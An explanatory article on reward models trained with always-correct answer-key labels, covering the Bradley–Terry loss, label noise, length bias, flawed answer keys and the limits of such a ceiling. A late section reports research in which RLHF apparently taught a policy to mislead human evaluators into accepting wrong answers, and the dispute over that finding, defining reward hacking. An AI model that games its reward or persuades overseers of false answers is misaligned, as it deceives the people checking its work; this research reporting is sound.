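# Reward models trained on oracle labels: using always-correct annotation as a ceiling for preference learning

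## What an oracle-labelled reward model is and what question it answers

A reward model is a language model modified to read a question and an answer and return a single number, higher for better answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question. A person marks the better answer in each pair, and training pushes that answer's number above the other's. For an oracle-labelled reward model, a script replaces the person. It checks both answers against a list of correct ones and marks the factually correct answer every time. The resulting model shows how good a reward model gets when the labels contain no mistakes. Comparing its error with an ordinary reward model's shows how much of the ordinary model's error comes from mistakes by the people or AI systems that labelled its data.

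### From two answers to a trained policy

The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a question, and an annotator picks one. The prompt, the answers and the annotator's choice, called the label, make up a preference pair, and developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these. They fit the reward model to the pairs and then use it to train another language model, the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the reward model the role that the environment has in ordinary reinforcement learning. A chess program gets its reward from the rules of chess, but a chatbot's developers have to build the source of reward themselves, and the policy will learn to write whatever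 that source scores too highly.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare answers rather than score them: a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the more accurate of two. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, and that developers use preferences where no right answer exists, such as when judging two poems. Oracle labelling departs somewhat from this practice by applying comparisons to questions that do have a right answer, because only then can anyone be certain that a label is wrong.

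Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature; it worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

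Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping the sign gives the loss for one pair, the quantity that training drives down:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this is logistic regression on differences in reward. The network is usually an ordinary language model with one extra layer that outputs the score. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct, so the "chosen" response is whichever one was labelled that way.

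### One pair, labelled twice

Suppose the question "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" gets two answers. The first is "Jupiter." The second is "Mercury. It is the closest planet to the Sun and the fastest, racing round its orbit in only 88 days, so its day is far shorter than that of any other planet." Jupiter is correct, because it rotates once in just under ten hours, while Mercury takes about 59 Earth days. The longer answer confuses a year with a day, but what it says about Mercury's position, speed and 88-day orbit is true.

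An annotator with a few hundred pairs still to do could easily choose Mercury. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both problems here among the common sources of error in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one. Rereading may not help much. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which followed annotators' reading through their mouse movements, found that they reread the answer they went on to choose more than the one they rejected, perhaps to confirm its quality. Spending more time probably helps. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who spent longer were more accurate, though they also "corrected" more labels that were already right. However, they were correcting labels filled in by an AI system, which is a different task from choosing between two answers.

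The script assigns the oracle label almost instantly. It looks up the question, finds "Jupiter" in the answer key, and marks the one-word answer as chosen, regardless of length or fluency.

As an invented example, suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Mercury answer a score of 1.2 and the Jupiter answer 0.4. The hurried annotator's label makes Mercury the chosen answer, so the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of that choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Under the oracle label, the difference is −0.8, the probability is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. A pair pushes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. The oracle label therefore pushes Jupiter up and Mercury down with a weight of 0.69, while the annotator's label pushes Mercury up and Jupiter down with a weight of 0.31.

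One such pair does little harm. But if hurried annotators tend to pick the longer answer across thousands of pairs, length starts to predict the label, and the loss falls when the reward model scores long answers higher.

### What the perfect labels isolate

Estimates of how often real labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 38.97% for HH-RLHF, a public set of 321,600 human comparisons, and at 3.58% for HelpSteer, a smaller set of 28,264. Neither figure is a count of factual mistakes, because preference sets of this kind rest on subjective judgement, and a label that the method flags as noise may be a mistake or a difference of taste.

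A reward model can also be bad for reasons other than bad labels. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The oldest model did no better than chance at telling right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct solution when that was the longer one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this bias towards length, were more likely to rank a correct solution below a wrong one when the correct solution was padded.

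The length error may have come from the labels. Annotators may have favoured long answers in one data set, and the curators may have overcorrected in another. Alternatively, the labels may have been fine, but the models had seen too few pairs that distinguished length from correctness. Tests on finished reward models cannot show which explanation is right.

An oracle-labelled run can separate some of the causes of a reward model's error. The experimenter keeps the pairs, base model and training settings of an ordinary run and replaces only the labels, using ones that are always correct. This removes annotator error, so any remaining error has another cause. The run therefore measures how good the reward model would be if the annotators never erred.

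The ceiling is the oracle-labelled model's score on a chosen test. Suppose a reward model trained on crowd workers' labels ranks the correct answer first in 78% of test pairs, and an otherwise identical model trained on oracle labels does so in 90%. The 12-point difference is due to annotation error. The remaining 10 points are due to everything else, such as too little data, too small a model, or kinds of answer that never appeared in training. Better annotators could recover some or all of the 12 points (the share they recover is called the gap recovered), but even perfect labelling would leave the other 10. Knowing this split beforehand would help a developer decide whether to pay for better labels.

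### The synthetic oracle of 2017

The idea goes back to experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned a reward from their choices through the Bradley–Terry loss, and a policy trained on that reward while more labels came in. To allow for careless answers, the fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

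All of these tasks had a built-in score, which the experimenters hid from the policy. They could therefore repeat each experiment with what they called a synthetic oracle. Instead of sending a pair of clips to a contractor, the program chose whichever clip had earned more of the true reward. If both had earned the same, as often happens in games where points are rare, it recorded indifference. The experimenters also trained policies directly on the true reward, without a reward model. The gap between direct training and the oracle run shows how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons, and the gap between the oracle run and the human run shows how much is lost by having people make those comparisons.

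Using human labels instead of the oracle's reduced performance only modestly. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did better. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the gap came from human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven rate at which labels arrived. Since an uneven rate isn't a labelling mistake, the gap doesn't measure annotator error alone. The human results also come from single runs, while the oracle results are averages of three or five.

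Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) formally defined the oracle in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning. Their simulated teacher has settings for randomness, short memory, accidental mistakes, skipped questions and ties, and the "Oracle" teacher has every failing switched off. They considered tests on this teacher alone unrealistic, so they switched on one failing at a time to measure the damage from each separately. One teacher, for instance, flips 10% of its labels. The algorithms they tried did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly when some labels were wrong.

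*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) identifies three differences between oracle and human labelling: the form of the labels, the number that can feasibly be collected, and the noise. An oracle-labelled run, as defined above, removes only the noise and keeps the form and number the same. This matters when comparing it with real annotators, because an oracle that gives exact scores, or labels ten times as many pairs, gains an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

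### Answer keys, gold models and experts

Researchers use "oracle", "gold" and "ground truth" for label sources that have little in common. Some theoretical work uses "oracle" even more loosely. *RRM* (2024), for example, assumes a "preference oracle" that gives the probability that one answer beats another, without claiming that the winner is correct.

An answer key is a set of reference answers, tests or proofs used to decide which answer is correct. Lambert describes preference pairs built this way in mathematics, where a correct solution beats an incorrect one, and in instruction following, where a few lines of code can check whether a reply is all in lowercase. Computing a label from a key involves no judgement, so the label is correct whenever the key is. If the key lists a wrong answer, the script that applies it will mark that answer correct every time.

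A key also reflects only one standard. In an example from Lambert, an annotator prefers a sentence about Paris, with a date and the Eiffel Tower, to the bare word "Paris". Both answers are correct, so a key cannot rank them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that the choice of standard can change which option a labeller prefers. In one of their clips, a car speeds towards a wall it has not yet hit; in the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. A labeller who adds up the reward within each clip picks the first, while one who judges the quality of the driving picks the second, and neither is mistaken. An oracle label, as the term is used here, is based only on factual correctness, not on clarity or tact.

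A gold reward model is a large reward model used in place of human annotators. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had one with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher, and trained smaller reward models on the result. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model to label up to 300,000 pairs, in a noiseless version and a noisy one. Noiseless labels always agree with the large model, but the large model can be wrong. If it has a length error of the kind that Fein and colleagues found, the labels will contain that error and still be treated as correct. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. This hardly matters for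 studying how a small reward model departs from a known target, but it makes the method unsuitable for measuring how much harm annotator error does.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends expert labels to guard against fluent wrong answers, and an astronomer would not be fooled by the Mercury answer. But the same textbook says that human judgements vary with instructions, fatigue and interface design as well as expertise, and hiring experts changes only the expertise. An expert panel is therefore a good annotation pipeline, meaning a realistic source of labels, and should be compared with the ceiling.

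Once the experimenter has a trustworthy answer key, she uses it to label pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and trains the reward model on those labels. She then measures two weights. The correctness weight is how much the reward difference changes when one answer is correct and the other is not, at equal length. The length weight is how much it changes per unit of difference in length, at equal correctness. Next, she trains the same model on labels from real annotation pipelines and compares the results. Finally, she checks whether the oracle run was a ceiling, because in 2017 human labels outperformed labels generated from the true reward on Ant and on the driving game Enduro.

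## Building the answer pairs and the always-correct labels

Before a script can compute oracle labels, the experimenter needs pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is not. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a good recipe for making such pairs, as part of a set of tests for finished reward models called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The correctness part of PPE was still in use in 2026, for instance in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The recipe also works for training pairs.

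### From prompts to pairs

The experimenter begins with prompts whose answers a program can check. Frick and colleagues took up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that code can check).

Next, a language model answers each prompt many times. In PPE, one model wrote all 32 answers to a given prompt, because a reward model in use has to rank many attempts by the same policy. Frick and colleagues repeated the process with four models. Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model they tested, scored 0.71 at separating right from wrong answers when Llama-3-8B had written them and 0.65 when GPT-4o-mini had, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the score depends on which model wrote the answers, an experimenter should sample from the model that will become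 the policy, or from one much like it. Some models kept writing almost identical programs for MBPP-Plus, so Frick and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for comments explaining each part of the code. The programs became more varied, and also longer.

A script then grades every answer with the benchmark's own checker. If all 32 are right or all 32 are wrong, the prompt yields no pair. Frick and colleagues also dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. When a model almost always fails a multiple-choice question, its rare correct answers may be lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. After this filtering and some random sampling, they had 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

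Each prompt contributed five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, for a total of 12,775. A prompt that passes the 10% filter has at least four answers of each kind, which allows at least 112 different pairs, and a prompt with 16 of each allows 256. Training on every possible pair would therefore give evenly split prompts more than twice the influence of the most lopsided ones, so a fixed number per prompt is safer.

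The experimenter then uses the grades to label the pairs. Before training, the experimenter sets aside some prompts, with all their pairs, for testing. If pairs about the shortest planetary day were in both the training and test sets, the reward model could pass by memorizing that "Jupiter" is the preferred answer. When Frick and colleagues later trained language models on MMLU-Pro and MATH questions, they likewise used only questions that were not in PPE.

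### What each source of truth misses

Exact matching compares the final answer with the key character by character, so it rejects correct answers written in a different form, such as 7/4 where the key has 1¾. Frick and colleagues avoided this by converting mathematical answers to symbols and using a solver to test whether they were equal. *Libra* (2025) instead prompts a language model to compare the answers, treating the reference answer as authoritative, allowing for differences in format and ignoring the derivation. This accepts more correct answers but introduces any mistakes the grading model makes.

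Checking only the final answer misses flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for a correct final answer and another for logically accurate and complete reasoning, and its reward depends only on the first. Correct answers can often come with flawed reasoning. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), experts read the reasoning behind correct answers to exam and maths questions with images and found enough flaws to remove 40% of the samples. Such flaws might be less common with text-only questions and newer models, but an experimenter who doesn't check the reasoning should describe the ceiling as one for correct final answers, not correct solutions.

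Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they miss any fault that those inputs don't trigger. They can also fail a good program for breaking a rule that wasn't in the instructions. Frick and colleagues found some MBPP-Plus instructions ambiguous, so they put the basic tests in the prompt as examples and graded programs on the remaining, more extensive tests.

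Experts can write answer keys for questions that no program can solve, but they may overlook a valid alternative, and they are expensive. Yasunaga and colleagues paid theirs $250 an hour. An expert produces a key by writing down the answer before seeing the candidates, rather than by reading two candidates and picking one, which produces an ordinary label.

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so the experimenter can check each claim separately. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) uses labels that mark every sentence as correct or incorrect. Such labels miss omissions, because an answer can consist entirely of true sentences and never address the question. The person or model checking the claims also needs a reliable reference for each one. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, has no such reference. GPT-4o sorted the benchmark's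 answers into accurate and inaccurate, so the labels come from an AI judge and are not oracle labels in the sense used here.

### Two right answers, two wrong answers and half-right ones

Two answers drawn at random will often both be right. In the data for *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, 86.86% of answers count as correct. If answers were independent, only about 23% of random pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. The real share is probably lower, because answers to an easy question tend to all be right.

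The simplest policy is to drop pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, as PPE does. The ceiling then measures only how well a reward model can tell right from wrong. A model could score 100% on such a test and still give the longer of two correct answers a higher reward every time. This policy also uses the answer key to select the data as well as to label it. Real annotators, who have no key, would spend part of their time on pairs that don't differ in correctness, so annotation would cost more than a comparison on the filtered pairs suggests.

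Alternatively, the experimenter can keep these pairs and mark them as ties. With d for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is smallest when d = 0, so training pulls the two scores together. Ties between a short and a long correct answer show the reward model directly that extra length earns nothing. The ceiling now covers the ability to score equally correct answers equally, and the test needs a rule for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Results with and without ties aren't comparable. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, including a subset of ties, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves that subset out because it does not fit the evaluation's format, so its score rests on 1,763.

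Labelling two wrong answers as a tie ignores the difference between them when one is nearly right. Yasunaga and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred when both were right or both were wrong, and discarded the pairs without a clear winner. That makes sense for a benchmark of human preferences, but in an oracle-labelled run, asking people would bring back the human judgement that the run is meant to remove.

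Grading by the share of correct claims gives nearly every pair a winner, but it can reward padding. If the long Mercury answer from the planet example is paired with "Saturn," both answers are wrong, but Mercury wins because it includes three true statements and the Saturn answer includes none. Adding true but irrelevant sentences can raise any answer's share, so a reward model trained on these labels would be right, by their standard, to favour length. Counting false claims instead has the opposite problem, since a longer answer has more chances to be wrong. An experimenter who wants to separate correctness from length should grade only the claims that answer the question.

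### Natural mistakes and planted ones

The experimenter can insert errors into an answer instead of waiting for a model to make them. The chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark described in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), consists of 129 prompts, each with an answer by GPT-4o and a version of that answer with factual errors inserted. This method produces a pair for every prompt, however easy, and the two versions can be so similar in length and style that these features don't reveal which one is correct.

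Frick and colleagues object that planted errors don't look like the ones models make on their own. A reward model could learn to spot edited sentences that don't fit their surroundings while learning little about facts. RewardBench 2 tested this by drawing wrong answers from ordinary outputs, from outputs of models instructed to make subtle factual errors, or from both. Reward models were least accurate on the ordinary mistakes. Part of that difficulty could come from the labels, since GPT-4o may misjudge the natural errors that are hardest to see. Still, the result suggests that a ceiling measured on planted errors would be too high for the mistakes a policy actually makes. But RewardBench 2 also found that natural errors yielded fewer test cases.

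Yasunaga and colleagues followed a procedure much like PPE's for their knowledge and maths questions. They picked a model at random, sampled ten answers from it, and kept one that reached the correct answer and one that did not. Because both answers came from the same model, a judge could not use differences in style between models to pick the correct one. They lost 20% of the prompts because all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. For their LaTeX tasks, however, the correct answer is always the data set's reference code and the wrong one is a model's attempt, so a judge could do well by recognising which code a model wrote.

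### Mistakes in the key

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found faulty answer keys while studying whether AI debate helps a weaker model grade a stronger one. They audited BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 Python tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. Language models reviewed each task's instructions, tests and reference solution, along with a transcript of two models arguing about the task, and flagged 646 tasks (57%). The most common problem was ambiguous instructions (552 cases), followed by faulty tests (358) and tests so weak that a trivial program could pass (243).

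In one task, the instructions include both the start and end dates in the count, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test accepts only nine. Another test requires three files in the same directory to have the same name, which no file system allows. Correct programs fail both tests, so an oracle label based on these tests would mark them as the worse answer.

Elasky and colleagues revised 768 tasks, 122 of which had passed the initial review, and excluded four. The 57% figure is rough, because language models did the flagging and the team informally checked only five transcripts. But the audit independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported, so many of the problems are probably real.

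For the experiments in their paper, they used other data: CodeContests+, a set of programming problems with improved tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles where an answer must match the hidden grid exactly. They left out mathematics because the reasoning in a transcript and the final number could support different verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, adds three sets of maths problems. They had to correct the labels in one of these sets, AnswerBench-IMO, before using it. They abandoned BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because the answer keys contained poor answers.

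Key errors limit the score that a reward model can get. By the standard of *RewardBench* (2024), a good reward model picks the verified better answer 100% of the time. Suppose instead that the key picks the wrong answer in 5% of test pairs. A perfect reward model disagrees with the key on those pairs and scores 95%. For an imperfect one, let a be its true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. It gets credit when it and the key are both right, and also when both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated,

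measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With e = 0.05, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 86%, and 78% is measured as 75.2%. The 12-point gap between the oracle and crowd-worker runs in the earlier invented example would shrink to 10.8 points. An experimenter who knows e can invert the formula to recover the true accuracies.

The model's mistakes may well be related to the key's, though. A model with a true accuracy of 90% could score anywhere from 85%, if it gets none of the same pairs wrong as the key, to 95%, if it gets all of them wrong. Training on the same key makes shared mistakes more likely. If the key marks every answer in the form 1¾ as wrong, the oracle-labelled model can learn to reject mixed numbers and be scored as correct for it on the test. If it learned all of the key's mistakes and made no others, it would score 100% with a true accuracy of 95%. The score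 also depends on the kind of mistake in the key. When the key rejects a valid answer and the experimenter pairs it with another correct one, even a perfect model can only guess. If all the bad pairs were of that kind, a perfect model would score 97.5% on average.

Estimating e requires checking a random sample of test pairs by hand. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Checking only the pairs on which the reward model and the key disagree finds errors faster, but it can only raise the model's score, because it misses the pairs on which both are wrong.

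### Length

For every pair, the experimenter should record the length of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, in words or in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Two summary statistics are the mean difference and the share of conflict pairs, in which the correct answer is shorter. The mean alone can be misleading. If the correct answer is ten words shorter in nine pairs and 90 words longer in the tenth, the mean difference is zero, but 90% of the pairs are conflict pairs.

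The balance varies with the subject, so a single average over all subjects would hide differences. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably always picks the longer answer. It picked the correct answer in 50% of pairs from MATH but only 31% from MBPP-Plus. If it does always pick the longer answer, about 69% of the programming pairs were conflict pairs. On English prompts in PPE's separate set of human votes, its choice matched the voters' 61% of the time.

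It also helps to mark each pair as a conflict pair or not and report test results for the two groups separately. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this because a reward model that favors longer answers gets high accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is longer.

If the chosen answers in the training pairs tend to be longer, or tend to be shorter, length helps predict the label even when every label is correct, and the reward model may learn to use it. Length balancing removes this correlation by discarding pairs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) sorts pairs into bins by the size of the length difference, in steps of ten, and balances each bin so that the longer answer is chosen as often as the shorter one. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses only two groups, according to whether the chosen answer is shorter, and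 samples from each to get a more even mix.

Here is an invented set of 10,000 pairs, with wide bins to keep the table short:

| Difference in length | Correct answer longer | Correct answer shorter | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 to 149 words | 2,700 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 150 words or more | 2,300 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |

Balancing within bins discards 40% of the data. Balancing only the totals would discard 30%, but most pairs with large differences would still favour the longer answer. Balancing within bins keeps 86% of the pairs with small differences but only 30% of those with the largest.

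*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) avoids discarding data by subtracting a length penalty from each answer's score before choosing the winner and loser, with the penalty set to bring the mean length difference between them close to zero. This method can't be applied directly to oracle labels, because a penalty large enough to change the winner would make the label wrong. But the experimenter can still use length to decide which answers to pair. A prompt with four correct and 28 incorrect answers offers 112 possible pairs, from which the experimenter can try to choose a few that are balanced in length before discarding any data.

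Balancing the training data for length doesn't guarantee a reward model that ignores length. In *A Long Way to Go*, balancing weakened the correlation between length and reward on STACK, a set of forum answers, but the correlation stayed strong on RLCD, a set with machine-generated preferences.

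## Training on error-free labels and what the model still fails to learn

An oracle-labelled reward model will still rank some wrong answers above correct ones, even with a faultless answer key and pairs balanced for length. In the invented comparison with crowd workers, the oracle run scored 90%, and these errors accounted for the remaining 10 points. The loss function shows how they can arise.

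A reward model can only respond to differences it can detect. Take a group of pairs that look the same to it, and let p be the share of them in which answer A is correct. With d for r(A) − r(B), the average loss over the group is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Suppose p is 0.7. The best score difference is then log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The model ranks A first every time and is wrong on 30% of the group, even though every label was right. Longer training doesn't help, because the loss is already at its minimum. (If p is exactly 1, there is no minimum and d keeps growing, which complicates reading the length and correctness weights.)

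To do better, the model needs information that distinguishes pairs where A is right from pairs where B is right. It may not have learned the relevant facts, or its input may omit them. With too few pairs, it will estimate p badly. And if a superficial feature predicts the label in the training data, the model can reach a low loss by relying on it, then fail on pairs where that feature no longer predicts the label.

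### Facts the model does not know

The oracle label on the planet question trains the reward model to rank "Jupiter" above "Mercury", but it carries no information about which planet is densest. If the test prompts are separate from the training prompts, a reward model that prefers "Earth" to "Jupiter" on the density question probably has that fact from the text its base model was trained on. Labels can still make a large difference. An untrained reward model may have the fact in its weights and still score answers by fluency, and training on thousands of pairs in which the true answer wins will push it to use facts it already has. But if the base model never learned which planet is densest, p is close to 0.5 and the reward model's preference is a guess.

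In mathematics and programming, the model more often lacks skill than facts. A standard reward model scores an answer without writing any working, so it can miss an error it would catch by checking the calculation line by line. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* argues that a verdict alone on each answer is not enough for hard questions, because updating what a model knows about one problem doesn't guarantee that it can handle the next. The paper instead trains its reward model to write out its reasoning about each sentence.

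The obvious way to test whether the reward model's errors come from missing knowledge is to train a larger model on the same pairs. Asking the base model the test questions without showing it any candidate answers takes less compute. If the base model mostly fails on the questions where the reward model errs and succeeds on the others, missing knowledge is probably the cause. This check is rough, since people and models can recognise an answer that they couldn't have produced.

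### Evidence missing from the input

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information for a model of any size to tell which answer is right. A disputed experiment on reading comprehension shows how easily this can go unnoticed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made a language model better at convincing people it was right without making it right more often. Their reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept only the correct answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones. The policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, chose an answer and argued for it, and a reward model scored the result. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

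With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, RLHF raised the rate at which evaluators approved the policy's answers by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With a second reward model, trained on human evaluations of arguments about these passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on that paper and found two problems in its code. Neither reward model was given the story. Each one scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story. Oracle labels would not have fixed this, because a reward model trained on them without the story would have learned which arguments sound like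 those that accompany correct answers.

The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions and found that, in about 86–88% of cases, the shortened one no longer contained enough to answer the question. If the policy answers the remaining 13% correctly and guesses on the other 87%, its accuracy can't exceed about 13 + 43.5 = 56.5%, unless the wording of the options gives the answer away. In the original experiment, accuracy stayed near 50%. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

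They then gave both models the full story. This required a newer policy model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The reward model still relied on ordinary human preferences, so the gain did not depend on oracle labels. When they hid the stories again but kept the other changes, final accuracy was little better than chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had kept the policy from learning to answer correctly.

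The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is weaker evidence about what caused the misleading arguments. They say that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking they reproduced, where reward hacking means that reward goes up while accuracy goes down. But when they hid the stories again, accuracy did not go down. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too, and the researchers did not test these separately. They also reran only one of the original paper's three set-ups, and without human evaluators.

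In reply, Wen and colleagues defended both choices as realistic. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, and that developers without much computing power often have to truncate their inputs. This is partly fair as a description of hurried annotation. However, they mentioned neither the truncation nor the reason for withholding the story in the paper, and their own human evaluators could see the passage during their three minutes. Measuring a ceiling with a reward model that can't see the story would show how well it can judge plausibility, but little about what better annotators could achieve.

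An experimenter can check for truncation before training. For the programming task in the same paper, Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of each problem description and found that truncation removed it in roughly 30% of cases. Checking whether an intact input contains enough evidence takes more work. One way is to give a capable person exactly what the reward model receives and see whether they can pick the correct answer.

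A model can misinterpret evidence even when it is available. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* gives the example of a question about when *1984* was written, paired with a document that correctly lists 1949 as the year of publication. The answer "George Orwell wrote it in 1949" seems to match the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948. A reward model that learns only that this answer is bad might learn to treat the document as unreliable.

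The paper compares three ways of training on questions people asked a search engine, each supplied with supporting documents. A reward model trained on one score per answer identified the worst of several answers 32% of the time. Training on a label for every sentence raised this to 35%, and adding written reasoning and labels for whether each sentence matched the documents raised it to 36%. Further training by reinforcement learning raised it to 37%. More detailed supervision helped, but most of the errors remained. Human annotators supplied the labels, so some of these errors may come from mistakes in the labels.

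### Too few examples

Oracle labels are easy to produce once an answer key exists, but the supply of suitable questions is limited. The five pairs that the PPE recipe takes from each prompt may contain several different mistakes, but they all concern the same facts. The number of prompts is probably a better measure of dataset size than the number of pairs when a model has to learn to judge new questions.

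Rare mistakes are the hardest for a reward model to learn to recognize. Suppose that in one answer pair in 2,000, the worse answer confuses miles with kilometres. A training set of 10,000 pairs will contain about five such pairs, and if each prompt supplies five pairs, all five could come from the same prompt. The reward model might then learn that one particular distance is wrong rather than learn to check units. If the mistake appears in only one pair in 10,000 and the pairs are independent, there is a 37% chance that the training set contains no example of it.

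To test for a shortage of data, the experimenter can train separate copies of the model on a quarter, half, and all of the prompts, then score each on the same test. If accuracy rose from 81% to 86% to 90%, more prompts would probably raise it further. If it rose from 89% to 89.8% to 90%, more prompts of the same kind would be unlikely to help much, and the remaining errors would have another cause. The added prompts need to be new, because extra pairs from old prompts could leave accuracy flat even when the model is short of data.

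Accuracy on the training pairs is a poor substitute for this test. A large network can memorize its training labels, so it may score close to 100% on them regardless of what it has learned about correctness. A wide gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the model has memorized labels, and more data is one remedy.

### Features that are easier than the truth

A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, even if the feature has nothing to do with correctness. Length is the familiar example, but negation can work the same way. If false statements in the training set use "not" more often than true ones, the model can do fairly well by giving lower scores to statements that contain it. The pairs it then ranks correctly produce smaller gradients. Only the pairs where the shortcut fails still produce large gradients towards a better rule, and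 there may be few of them.

Such a shortcut can have effects far from the questions that the labels covered. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones and then tested them on politics. They used four data sets:

- TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw false answers from language models
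- FEVER, claims about people, places and other subjects with Wikipedia pages
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that they had GPT-4 and Gemini write.

They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) on each set, and repeated every combination on five random splits of the data. For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style.

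In 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and model size, the reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This slant usually grew with model size. It was strongest on labour unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the models gave the right-leaning statements higher scores.

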